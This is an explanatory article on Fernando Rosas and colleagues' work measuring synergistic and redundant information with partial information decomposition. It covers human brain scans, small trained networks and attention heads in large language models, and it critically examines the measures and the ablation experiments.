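# Fernando Rosas on synergistic information in artificial neural networks

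## How synergy is defined, and the brain study that prompted the work (2010–2022)

Synergistic information is information about some quantity that is available only from several variables taken together. Researchers use this concept from information theory to describe how information is distributed across the parts of a brain or a trained neural network. When a network solves a task, each neuron may carry its own piece of the answer, many neurons may carry the same piece, or the answer may exist only in their combination. All three arrangements can produce the same output, so researchers can't tell from the network's score on the task which one it uses.

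Fernando Rosas, a complexity scientist at the University of Sussex, works on ways to measure this difference in both brains and artificial networks. His regular co-authors are Pedro Mediano, of the computing department at Imperial College London, and the neuroscientist Andrea Luppi.

### Mutual information and its parts

The measurements rest on mutual information, a quantity from the theory that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In symbols,

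I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y at the outset and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. If X is a perfect copy of a coin toss Y, the mutual information is 1 bit. If X and Y are independent, it is 0.

The same formula works with two sources (the variables that carry information) and one target (the variable the information is about). I(X₁,X₂;Y) is then the total information that X₁ and X₂ together carry about Y, but it does not show how each source contributes to that total. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) use eyesight to illustrate the different kinds of contribution in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*. Each eye sees a part of the periphery that the other cannot, which is unique information. Colour is still visible with either eye closed, so it is largely redundant information. Stereoscopic depth is synergistic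 information because it requires both eyes.

Interaction information was long the usual measure for three variables. It is the information two sources jointly provide about a target, minus what each provides alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that this figure equals synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. In one of their examples, the system contains half a bit of each and the measure is zero. With three sources, the measure is even more ambiguous. It equals +1 bit both when the sources are identical copies of the target, which is pure redundancy, and when the target depends on the parity of three independent bits, which is pure synergy.

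Williams and Beer proposed to separate the parts instead. Their partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information from two sources into redundancy R, which each source provides on its own, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one source provides, and synergy S:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Anyone who has the joint probabilities can compute the three left-hand sides. But as Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, the three equations have four unknowns on the right. Shannon's theory does not include a fourth equation, so a researcher has to supply one, usually by choosing a formula for R, called a redundancy function. The other three terms then follow by subtraction.

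### Two redundancy functions

Williams and Beer proposed their own function, I_min, to measure redundancy. For each possible outcome of the target, it calculates how much each source reduces the surprise of that outcome and takes the smaller amount. Redundancy is the average of these smaller amounts, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

Minimum mutual information (MMI) leaves out the step through individual outcomes. Redundancy is simply the smaller of the two single-source informations:

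R = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

With this R in the three equations, the less informative source has no unique information at all, and synergy comes out as the joint information minus the larger single-source information:

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

Synergy under MMI is therefore the information the weaker source adds once the stronger one is known. The justification for MMI comes from Barrett (2014), who proved in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* that a class of earlier measures, including I_min, reduces to MMI when all the variables are jointly Gaussian (they follow bell curves with linear relationships) and the target is a single variable. MMI became a common choice for brain recordings because they are often close to Gaussian and it is easy to compute.

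Barrett's formulas also show that a positive synergy score doesn't prove that a system computes anything intricate. Suppose two uncorrelated sources each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target. The target is then just a weighted sum of the two plus noise, yet MMI gives about 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.29 bits of synergy. Barrett traced the surplus of synergy over redundancy to the logarithm in Shannon's definition of information. The surplus disappears if one measures information as a reduction in variance instead.

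### Worked cases in bits

The table illustrates the terms with small logic functions. Both inputs are fair coin tosses, independent except in the third row. I_min and MMI give the same values in every row.

| Target Y | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: 1 if the inputs differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (X₁) | 0 |
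| Copy of X₁, where X₂ = X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND: 1 if both inputs are 1 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The pair (X₁,X₂) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are as expected. For exclusive-or (XOR), knowing one input leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, while knowing both determines it, so the whole bit of information is synergy.

The output of AND is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. An input of 0 determines the output, while an input of 1 leaves 0 and 1 equally likely. On average, knowing one input leaves half a bit of uncertainty, so each input alone provides 0.311 bits. Under MMI, all 0.311 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

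*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) contains the opposite reading, based on the argument that independent inputs cannot have any information in common. On this reading, each input provides 0.311 bits of unique information, and only 0.189 bits are synergy. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) could report agreement only that the redundancy of AND lies between 0 and 0.311 bits. Those who accept redundancy between independent inputs call it mechanistic because the rule that produces the output creates the overlap. In AND, a 0 on either input is enough to reveal that the output is 0.

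### Two independent bits

The last row of the table is harder to defend. Its target is the two coin tosses written side by side, with X₁ supplying the first digit and X₂ the second. Intuitively, there are two bits of unique information and nothing else. But MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy, because it takes the smaller of the amounts the two sources provide, and each provides 1 bit. The joint information is 2 bits, so 1 bit of synergy is left over. I_min gives the same result because each of the four outcomes has 2 bits of surprise and either source removes 1 bit, so the minimum is 1 for every outcome.

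In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), Harder and colleagues objected that both functions can count two sources as redundant because they provide the same amount of information, even when the information itself differs. This objection has persisted since. They proposed that any good measure should satisfy an "identity property", meaning that when the target is a copy of the two sources, redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero for independent bits.

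One reply is that relabeling the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 as A, B, C and D changes no probabilities, but leaves nothing in the target to indicate which part came from which source. If redundancy should depend only on probabilities, there is no reason to prefer the description of the target as two separate digits. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) accepts that I_min confuses the amount of information with its content, but argues that a measure can violate the identity property without doing so, for instance if redundancy means shared knowledge in the game-theoretic sense.

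The reply may justify a measure that gives a positive figure here, but it doesn't much help anyone who wants to read 1 bit of synergy as a sign that two parts are working together. The case is common in practice, because the natural target in a neural network is often a whole layer, and in a brain it is the joint future state of several regions. Two neurons that pass independent signals through to the next layer match the last row of the table exactly, and MMI would assign them positive synergy.

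### Why no function has won

Many researchers have tried to find a better measure. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 and report no consensus on which is best. They also checked each measure against about twenty properties that people have wanted redundancy to have, and collected the proofs that some of these properties can't hold together.

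One such conflict explains why the two-bit result is hard to avoid. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) showed that a well-motivated decomposition for two sources could not extend to more sources without negative terms. In their example, the three sources are two independent bits and their XOR, and the target is a copy of all three. Any two of the sources are independent and together determine the whole target, so by the identity property no pair shares any information. The three sources therefore make separate contributions of 1 bit each, but the target contains only 2 bits, so some other term must be negative. A researcher must give up non-negative terms, the identity property or the freedom to relabel outcomes. MMI and I_min keep the terms non-negative for any number of sources but give up the identity property, which leads to their result for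 two independent bits.

A second conflict arises with only two sources. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, so the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other part given the first. Liardi and colleagues prove that no redundancy function satisfying Williams and Beer's original axioms can obey such a rule. Suppose the sources are two independent bits, X₁ and X₂, and the target consists of X₁ and the XOR of the two. Neither source alone provides any information about the XOR. Once the XOR is fixed, each source determines the other, so both provide the same full bit about X₁, and the redundancy adds up to 1 bit. In the other order, X₂ provides no information about X₁, and once X₁ is fixed, X₁ provides no further information as a source, so the total is 0. Redundancy about a target with many parts, such as a layer of neurons,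 therefore cannot be calculated by adding up the parts one after another.

Riedl and Rosas note that many of the formulations agree in practical cases, and conclude that the choice among them should depend on the data and the problem. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues ran their analyses with both MMI and I_min. They concede that neither function has a meaningful operational interpretation, but chose them because earlier studies of neural data had used them and because both make it possible to estimate synergy among many sources without the full decomposition.

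The full decomposition is impractical to compute for any sizeable system. Two sources give 4 terms, three give 18 and four give 166, because the terms include mixtures such as information that one source shares with the synergy of two others. For eight sources, Williams and Beer put the number above 5 × 10²². Most applied work therefore computes pairwise synergy, taking the units two at a time and averaging over the pairs. This makes large systems tractable but misses anything that appears only in larger groups. For example, when a target is the parity of three independent bits, every pair of sources has zero synergy.

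### Synergy in the human brain

Luppi and colleagues applied the pairwise approach to the brain in their 2022 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*. Luppi wrote the first draft, Mediano was among those who conceived the study, and Rosas contributed to the data analysis. The team analyzed functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest from the Human Connectome Project. They divided each brain into 232 regions and tracked each region's activity through its blood-oxygen signal.

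They measured how much information the present state of each pair of regions gives about the pair's next state, and split that information using an extension of PID to systems that change over time, with MMI as the measure of redundancy. They then added up each region's synergy with all the others and ranked the 232 regions by the total. They did the same for redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other. A region with a high score ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy, but it may still have more redundancy than synergy in bits.

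Redundancy dominated in the regions that handle movement and the senses, including most visual areas. Synergy dominated in the association cortex, which combines inputs from across the brain, and especially in the default mode and fronto-parietal networks. When the researchers compared this pattern with a database of thousands of published imaging studies, the most redundant regions matched terms such as hearing, vision and motion, and the most synergistic regions matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control. Redundancy was also stronger between regions with a direct white-matter connection, and synergy between regions without one. The paper's title calls the high-synergy regions a "synergistic core".

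Barrett's theorem partly supports the choice of MMI, but it covers a single target variable, and the target here was the joint state of two regions. Luppi and colleagues also reduced the signals to binary values, which removes the Gaussian assumption, and found similar results. When they scrambled the synergy values or the signals, the links to brain anatomy disappeared.

Luppi and colleagues also compared the human scans with scans of ten awake macaques. Synergy made up a larger share of the total information flow in humans than in macaques, while the share of redundancy was the same. The prefrontal cortex, among the most synergistic regions in humans, tended towards redundancy in macaques. The comparison with chimpanzees used only anatomy, and the areas of cortex that have expanded most in humans relative to chimpanzees tended to have high synergy scores. The macaque result needs more caution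 than the map of the human brain because the human scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds and the macaque scanner every 2.6 seconds, and the cortex had to be divided differently for each species. Luppi and colleagues report that the difference between humans and macaques held up under alternative analyses.

Imperial College London's news item *Study reveals how human brains have evolved to be smarter* suggested that artificial intelligence might one day emulate these ways of processing information. The study could not establish what synergy is for, because it found synergy in regions associated with complex thought in brains that had finished developing, and nobody had removed the synergy to see what would fail. Proca and colleagues later asked how and why a cognitive system becomes highly synergistic. They looked for an answer in small artificial networks, which a researcher can train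 from scratch on a chosen task and then take apart.

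## Small networks trained on logic gates and pairs of tasks (2022–2024)

First author Alexandra Proca, of Imperial College London, and five co-authors, including Rosas, Luppi and Mediano, posted the first version of their paper in October 2022. *PLOS Computational Biology* published the final version in June 2024.

Proca and colleagues suspected that synergy helps a network learn many different things. A network trained on two tasks could use separate neurons for each, and those neurons would hold mostly unique information. It could also use the same neurons for both tasks and distinguish the tasks by the neurons' combined activity, which would appear as synergy. The researchers expected separate neurons to make a network more robust and shared neurons to make it more flexible.

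### Measuring synergy between layers

An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts the weights. Most neurons in this study used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero when the sum is negative. Most networks had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of ten neurons each.

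After training a network, the researchers froze its weights, ran it on test inputs and recorded every neuron's activity. They took two neurons from one layer as the sources and the joint state of the next layer as the target. They decomposed the information for each pair, averaged over all the pairs in the layer, and divided by the mutual information. The scores are shares, so synergy can rise only if redundancy or unique information falls.

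A small hand-built network shows what such a score means. One neuron is active only when the two inputs are 1 and 0, and another only when they are 0 and 1. The next layer adds their signals to get the XOR of the inputs. Each neuron alone provides 0.311 bits about the result, and the two together provide the full bit. Under MMI, 0.311 bits are redundant and 0.689 bits are synergy. If either neuron fails, the network gets one of the four possible inputs wrong.

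However, using a whole layer as the target can overstate synergy. If the next layer stores two independent signals side by side, both MMI and I_min classify half of the information as synergy, as they do for two independent coin tosses. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with continuous signals. In its test case, each source is a noisy reading of a different, independent feature of the target. The redundancy should be zero, but it is half a bit under MMI and also positive under I_min. Subtraction then gives half a bit of synergy under MMI too. Kolchinsky doesn't discuss the experiments by Proca and colleagues, so any implications for them have to be inferred from the definitions.

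### Dropout and redundancy

The simplest tasks were two logic gates with two binary inputs. COPY requires no synergy, because the network only had to output the first input and ignore the second. An XOR network had to output whether the inputs differed, which requires only synergy.

The researchers trained these networks with dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. They set the probability of switching off a neuron to 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Redundancy in the hidden layers increased with more dropout for both gates. A network that may lose any neuron during training does better if other neurons carry the same information.

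Dropout also reduced both redundancy and synergy between the inputs and the first layer in COPY networks, while XOR networks preserved both. Proca and colleagues conclude that dropout encourages a network to discard unnecessary input.

COPY requires no synergy, so these networks should have had little synergy to lose. But a first layer that carries both input bits matches the case of two coin tosses side by side, with 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Both figures fall to zero once the layer discards the second bit. The synergy in these COPY networks could therefore have come entirely from a bit that they carried without using.

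### Removing the most synergistic neurons

The researchers also used the same networks for a test that was impossible in the 2022 brain study. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer. Then they removed neurons one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic, and measured how well the network still performed. They removed a neuron by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. The researchers call this lesioning, but the more common term in AI research is ablation.

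Removing the most synergistic neurons reduced performance more than removing the least synergistic ones, especially in XOR networks. Networks trained with dropout could lose more low-synergy neurons without harm, but XOR networks still deteriorated quickly when they lost high-synergy neurons. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, even when the most synergistic were removed first.

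Proca and colleagues offer three explanations, which can all be true at once. Synergistic neurons may hold more information between them than other neurons hold individually. The information they hold may be exactly what a task like XOR needs. It may also be more fragile, since the loss of one neuron affects everything that neuron encodes jointly with others. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, and Proca and colleagues leave that to future work.

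Part of the result also follows from the formula. Under MMI, synergy is the information that the weaker source adds to the stronger, and the stronger adds at least as much to the weaker. A neuron with a high score therefore has information that its partners, taken one at a time, lack, so it is not very surprising that removing such a neuron lowers accuracy. The formula doesn't guarantee this loss, though, because several of the remaining neurons may together supply the missing information, and the next layer may hold information that the task doesn't require.

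Removing the least synergistic neurons first may largely mean removing silent ones. A ReLU neuron can end up with an output of zero for every input. Such a neuron adds no information to any partner, so its synergy is zero, and removing it changes nothing. This too is reasoning from the definitions, and its importance depends on how many neurons were silent. The captions of the supplementary figures list repetitions with larger layers and with I_min, but no comparison between neurons matched for activity or for total information. A stricter test would remove neurons that are equally informative on their own but differ in synergy.

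### Agents that learn a second task

The next experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The agents acted in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D environment for testing common-sense physical reasoning. Each agent stood on a platform between two pits, one in front and one behind, and could not see into either. One pit held a reward of 4 and the other a penalty of 1. Barriers around the agent represented bits, with a wall for 0 and a cardboard box for 1, and a logic gate applied to these bits gave the direction of the reward.

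Some agents first learned XOR with two barriers and then a three-barrier version, where the answer depended on the parity of all three bits. Others learned the two-barrier task and then versions with longer platforms, which kept the same rule but put the reward farther away. At each stage of training, the researchers tested each agent on every barrier arrangement in its curriculum, so that changes in the scores could not come from changes in the test inputs.

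Synergy rose significantly between the end of the two-bit task and the end of the three-bit task (p below 0.01, n = 20), although the agents never fully mastered the three-bit task. It did not rise significantly when only the distance grew, even though the agents learned all of those tasks. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy increases when a network has to integrate an additional source of information, and that learning another task is not enough. The distance curriculum is a useful control because it also involved more training and new tasks.

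It is less clear what the agents did with the third bit. Because three-bit parity has no pairwise synergy, the rise cannot be a direct measurement of the three-way computation. It must come from how the layers represent the bits before producing the answer, and passing the third bit along would be enough to cause it. Suppose the first layer initially passes on the left and right bits and ignores the front one. Only one of the three pairs of inputs then has any synergy under MMI, and the average is a third of a bit. If the layer starts passing on the front bit as well, every pair has 1 bit of synergy, so the average triples before the network has combined any of the bits.

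The same arithmetic may explain why synergy was highest between the input and the first layer in both the logic-gate and the Animal-AI networks. This is roughly the reverse of the brain map, in which the regions closest to the senses were mostly redundant. Proca and colleagues call the finding preliminary because they did not control for layer size. A logic gate has only two inputs to pair, while a hidden layer has ten neurons. The input bits also vary independently, so a first layer that passes them on intact would score high for synergy whatever the later layers do.

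### Two tasks in one network

The last set of experiments used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step and so have a simple form of memory. Each network had one hidden layer of ten neurons. The tasks came from NeuroGym, a collection modeled on neuroscience experiments. In each task, the network received two stimuli and had to indicate which was stronger.

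The stimuli arrived in one of two "modalities", which were separate groups of input channels. In the plain tasks, the other modality was empty. In the contextual tasks, it contained a second set of stimuli that the network had to ignore. Each modality had a plain and a contextual task, making four tasks and six possible pairs. The researchers called a pair congruent if both tasks used the same modality (two pairs) and incongruent if they used different ones (four pairs). An extra input told the network which task it was doing.

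They trained networks on each pair in two ways. In sequential training, a network was trained on one task for 40,000 steps and then on the other for another 40,000, so it could forget the first while learning the second. In interleaved training, it was trained on both together for 80,000 steps and had to remain able to do both.

Sequential and interleaved training led to similar accuracy and synergy on congruent pairs of tasks. On incongruent pairs, sequentially trained networks partly forgot the first task, and interleaved networks had higher accuracy and synergy. Among the interleaved networks, those trained on incongruent pairs had more synergy than those trained on congruent pairs (p < 0.0001, n = 60). Both methods used the same number of training steps, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference between them.

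Proca and colleagues interpret this as evidence that synergy supports the integration of different modalities. But none of the four tasks requires a network to combine the two modalities in one decision. As they explain, an incongruent pair requires the network to switch between the modalities, attending to one and ignoring the other.

Switching between tasks can involve real synergy when both are contextual, because stimuli are present in both modalities and only the task signal determines which ones matter. The signal and the stimuli together are then informative in a way that neither is alone. In the pair of plain tasks, however, one modality is always empty, and the network could apply the same comparison to whatever arrives. Yet the paper reports consistently higher synergy for the individual incongruent pairs, apparently including this one, than for the congruent pairs. That would fit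 a simpler explanation, that a network scores higher because it keeps two separate signals available.

A newer measure could help decide between these explanations. Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), including Rosas and Mediano, describe it in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*. They take the total information that a system's past carries about its future and subtract the smallest total compatible with the same relationships between each single past variable and each single future variable. The remainder is information that pairwise relationships cannot account for. They first tested the measure on three toy systems of two variables. A version of XOR contained such information, but when each variable copied its own past or the other's, the remainder was close to zero, with small numerical errors. They also found such information in linear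 systems where each variable depended on the past of both, and it was highest when this coupling was strong and the noise in the two variables was uncorrelated. Their algorithm assumes Gaussian variables. This suits the decision-task networks better than the logic gates, since Proca and colleagues already used a Gaussian method to estimate information in the decision-task networks.

### The problem with shares

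The scores in all three sets of experiments are shares of mutual information, which can mislead when the totals differ. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025) show this in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, using two correlated sources and a target that equals their average plus noise. More noise reduces the total information. With the values they use, it also lowers the synergy share under MMI from about 56% at the lowest noise level to about a quarter at the highest, even though the target still depends on the sources in the same way.

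The same paper reports this effect across randomly generated Gaussian systems, with 10,000 at each of two levels of total information. Unique information dominated in most systems at about 1.4 bits, while synergy dominated in most at about 4.3 bits. With little noise, two sources together can determine the target almost exactly, but either one alone leaves uncertainty about the other's contribution. The joint information therefore keeps growing after the single-source information has leveled off, and MMI counts the difference as synergy.

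To fix this, they compare a system with many random systems that have the same total information, and report where its synergy falls among them. They tried this on brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Measured as shares of mutual information, synergy and redundancy showed few significant changes and no consistent pattern across the three drugs. The comparison with random systems showed higher synergy and lower redundancy for all three.

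This matters most for the decision tasks. A network that retains two modalities probably carries more information from one time step to the next than a network that needs only one or has forgotten how to use the other, and that alone would tend to raise its synergy share. The paper on null models cites the work by Proca and colleagues but does not reanalyze it, so the size of this effect in their networks is unknown.

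### Roles for the three kinds of information

Proca and colleagues conclude from the three sets of experiments that redundancy makes a network robust, unique information lets neurons specialize, and synergy supports integration, flexibility and efficient encoding. They argue that synergy is efficient because the number of possible combinations of neurons grows exponentially with network size.

The evidence for the role of redundancy is the strongest. Dropout raised measured redundancy, and the same networks then withstood the loss of more neurons, a result that does not depend on any redundancy function. The role of unique information is mostly conjecture. The paper's main example is the visual cortex, where some cells respond to one small part of the visual field, and the authors say their ideas about specialization still need testing. MMI is poorly suited to such a test because it never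 assigns unique information to the less informative neuron of a pair.

The experiments support an association between synergy and tasks that draw on several sources of information, but they do not establish that networks use synergy to combine those sources. The paper's plain-language summary goes further, stating that neurons in flexible learning "work together to represent information more abstractly", but none of the experiments measured how abstract a representation was.

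Proca and colleagues also predict that neurons in the brain that respond to combinations of stimuli and tasks, which are found especially in the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, will be synergistic. They expect neurons that respond to one particular feature to hold mostly unique and redundant information.

### Checks and limits

The researchers repeated the logic-gate and Animal-AI analyses with I_min and found the same patterns, with slightly higher synergy under MMI. This shows that the results don't depend on the details of one formula, but it doesn't rule out the problem of independent signals, which affects both functions. Riedl and Rosas now recommend checking synergy claims with a second measure from a different family that could give a different result. For the decision tasks, Proca and colleagues used only MMI, reasoning that the two functions are very similar for Gaussian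 variables. The proof that the two are identical covers only single-variable targets, and the target here was a layer of ten neurons.

The probabilities were also difficult to estimate. For the logic gates and Animal-AI, the researchers sorted each neuron's activity into a few bins and counted how often each combination occurred. They got qualitatively similar results with four other binning schemes, which used 3, 4, 5 or 10 bins. Riedl and Rosas warn that such simple counting tends to overestimate mutual information and inflate synergy when data are scarce. The logic gates are the least exposed to this error because they have only four possible inputs and a trained network always responds to the same input in the same way.

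The effects of dropout and ablation also appeared in networks with twenty neurons per layer. For the logic gates, using all of a layer's neurons together as sources led to similar conclusions about dropout and task as using them in pairs.

Proca and colleagues name the size of their networks as a limitation, along with the lack of an agreed redundancy function and the reliance on pairs. Their networks had tens of neurons, while state-of-the-art networks typically had many thousands or more. They consider the agreement across different tasks and training methods encouraging, but call for replications with larger networks, other architectures and more complex tasks.

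## From ten neurons to large language models (2025–January 2026)

A full decomposition is impractical even for the small networks that Proca and colleagues studied, so they mostly worked with pairs of neurons. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by computing averages over the decomposition's terms instead of the individual terms. They define two such averages, which need no redundancy function and can include every neuron in a layer at once. The first version of the paper called them "Shannon invariants".

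### Two averages that need no redundancy function

The average degree of redundancy is the number of sources that each provide a typical bit of the information on their own. To compute it, one adds up what each source provides alone and divides by what all the sources provide together:

r̄ = [I(X₁;Y) + … + I(Xₙ;Y)] / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

The sum counts a piece of information three times if three sources each provide it, and omits any piece that only a combination of sources provides. The size of these pieces depends on the redundancy function, but the average is the same for any decomposition that satisfies the basic PID equations.

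The average degree of vulnerability is the number of sources that a typical bit cannot do without. Here one adds up the information that each source contributes when all the others are already known:

v̄ = [I(X₁;Y | all others) + … + I(Xₙ;Y | all others)] / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

The formulas give these values for some simple cases:

| Sources and target | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
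| Two identical copies of the target | 2 | 0 |
| XOR of two bits | 0 | 2 |
| AND of two bits | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| Two independent bits side by side | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of three bits | 0 | 3 |

For two independent bits, both averages are 1, as expected for purely unique information. MMI gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, which also average to 1, so the dispute over this case no longer affects the result. Three-bit parity, which pairwise synergy does not detect at all, has the highest vulnerability in the table.

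The averages lose detail. Gutknecht and colleagues give an example with four sources, where two encode one bit through their XOR and the other two each hold a copy of a second bit. Both averages are again 1, although no information in the system is unique to any source. Computing the averages separately for each pair reveals the difference, but only if the researcher already knows which sources to group.

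### Redundancy and vulnerability across layers

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and measured three hidden layers of five neurons each, with the correct digit as the target. The networks rounded every neuron's activity to one of eight levels, both during and after training. Without rounding or added noise, a layer can in theory preserve every detail of its input, and its mutual information reveals little about how it encodes the digit.

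Redundancy rose sharply at the start of training, while vulnerability fell as training went on. By the end, the two deeper layers had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability than the first. The researchers attribute this to deeper layers holding less information, which leaves more room to store multiple copies of what remains. Results from a network that compresses and reconstructs images of faces were consistent with this explanation. When they narrowed its middle layer from 128 neurons to between 12 and 20, redundancy in that layer fell and vulnerability rose.

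They also switched off neurons in the digit networks one at a time. A neuron's contribution to vulnerability predicted how much accuracy the network lost without it. Training with dropout lowered vulnerability and made the networks more resistant to damage. This improves on the earlier ablation experiments because vulnerability, unlike pairwise synergy, counts only information that the rest of the layer lacks.

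The same method gives some support to the 2022 brain map without relying on MMI. In magnetic recordings from 54 people at rest, regions for movement and the senses received highly redundant information. Vulnerability was low overall but higher in the association cortex. But the analysis assumed linear relationships between regions, and the pattern varied from person to person.

The number of quantities to compute grows only linearly with the number of sources, but most of them involve the joint activity of nearly all the sources, which is hard to estimate from limited data. In the face network with a 128-neuron middle layer, vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error. A likely reason is that with so many neurons, almost every image produces a distinctive pattern even after one neuron is removed. A language model with hundreds of components would probably have the same problem.

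### Measuring a language model

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues returned to analysing pairs and closely followed the method of the 2022 brain study. Urbina-Rodriguez, of Imperial College London and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, is the first of eight authors. Rosas is the third, and the others include Luppi and Mediano.

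A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, networks whose layers each contain several attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head weights the tokens so far and brings information from them to the current position. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, this block consists of many smaller networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

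The researchers treated each head or expert as the counterpart of a brain region. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, abstract or creative thinking, and social understanding. The tasks ranged from correcting "He go to school every day" to inventing a sport for Mars. The model generated 100 tokens for each prompt, and at every token the researchers recorded the length (L2 norm) of the vector that each head or expert produced. This gave them a series of 100 numbers for each head or expert on each prompt.

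They then applied the brain study's extension of PID, called integrated information decomposition (ΦID), to every pair of series. It splits the information that the pair's present state carries about its next state:

I(X¹ₜ, X²ₜ ; X¹ₜ₊₁, X²ₜ₊₁)

ΦID applies PID's four types of information to both the present and the next state, which gives sixteen combinations. For example, information has been copied if only one head carries it at the current token and both carry it at the next. The study used the two combinations in which synergy remains synergy and redundancy remains redundancy from one token to the next.

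As in the brain study, the researchers averaged synergy and redundancy over each head's pairs, ranked all the heads in the model by each average, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. The resulting synergy-redundancy rank is relative, so it does not show whether a head's synergy or redundancy is larger in bits.

### A synergistic middle

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the average rank was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late ones. This held for attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and for experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They call the middle layers a synergistic core and the rest a redundant periphery. The small networks had nearly the opposite pattern, with synergy highest between the input and the first layer. However, the target there was the next layer, while in the language models it was the same pair of units one step later.

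To find out whether the transformer design alone produces the arch, they measured Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. The arch was absent in the earliest snapshots and formed gradually, which is good evidence that the pattern is learned, at least in this model. They also suggest that the core may mark learned competence or intelligence, but many properties of a network change during training, so the timing doesn't show that this one contributes to the model's abilities.

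The researchers also drew the pairwise values as two networks. The synergy network had short paths between its heads, and the redundancy network divided more clearly into groups. The 2022 study had found the same contrast in the brain.

### What persistent synergy measures

In some cases, persistent synergy does mean that two units jointly maintain something. Suppose two units each switch randomly between 0 and 1, but whether they match never changes. Together they predict whether they will match in the next state, though neither unit alone predicts anything about that state. This is 1 bit of persistent synergy.

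Two unrelated units can score even higher. Suppose each holds its own random bit and repeats it at every step. The pair then carries 2 bits about its future, and no information passes between the units. ΦID with MMI usually takes the smallest of the four unit-to-unit mutual informations as the persistent redundancy, which is zero here. The remaining equations then give 2 bits of persistent synergy, and the other terms, some of them negative, cancel out.

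The same arithmetic applies to continuous values. Two heads whose output lengths drift slowly and independently would have persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. A high rank could therefore partly reflect steady activity unrelated to that of other heads. This follows from the definitions, but the paper reports no test of how much of the core such activity explains. The estimator by Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues could help measure this.

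It is also unclear which redundancy function the study used. Its methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas say the same analysis used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. The two functions might rank the heads differently.

Reducing each head's output to its length discards the vector's direction, which holds most of its content, so two outputs of equal length can mean entirely different things. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and note that they did not measure ordinary feed-forward blocks, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge. Because each time step is a whole token, the method does not track how heads in successive layers combine information while the model computes a single token.

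### Removing and disturbing heads

The researchers next switched off heads or experts in order of synergy-redundancy rank, starting with the highest, and compared the effect with that of five random orders. At each token, they compared the probabilities the intact and damaged models assigned to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Both models received the intact model's text, so an early change could not accumulate over the rest of the answer.

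In all four models, ablation in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than ablation in random order. The divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not whether the answers got worse, since a damaged model may choose different words and still answer correctly.

A second experiment measured errors directly, using the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The researchers added random noise to some of the weights in the highest-ranked 25% of heads, rather than removing the heads. This reduced accuracy substantially more than disturbing randomly chosen heads did. Disturbing the most redundant heads did the least harm, as expected if other heads carry the same information.

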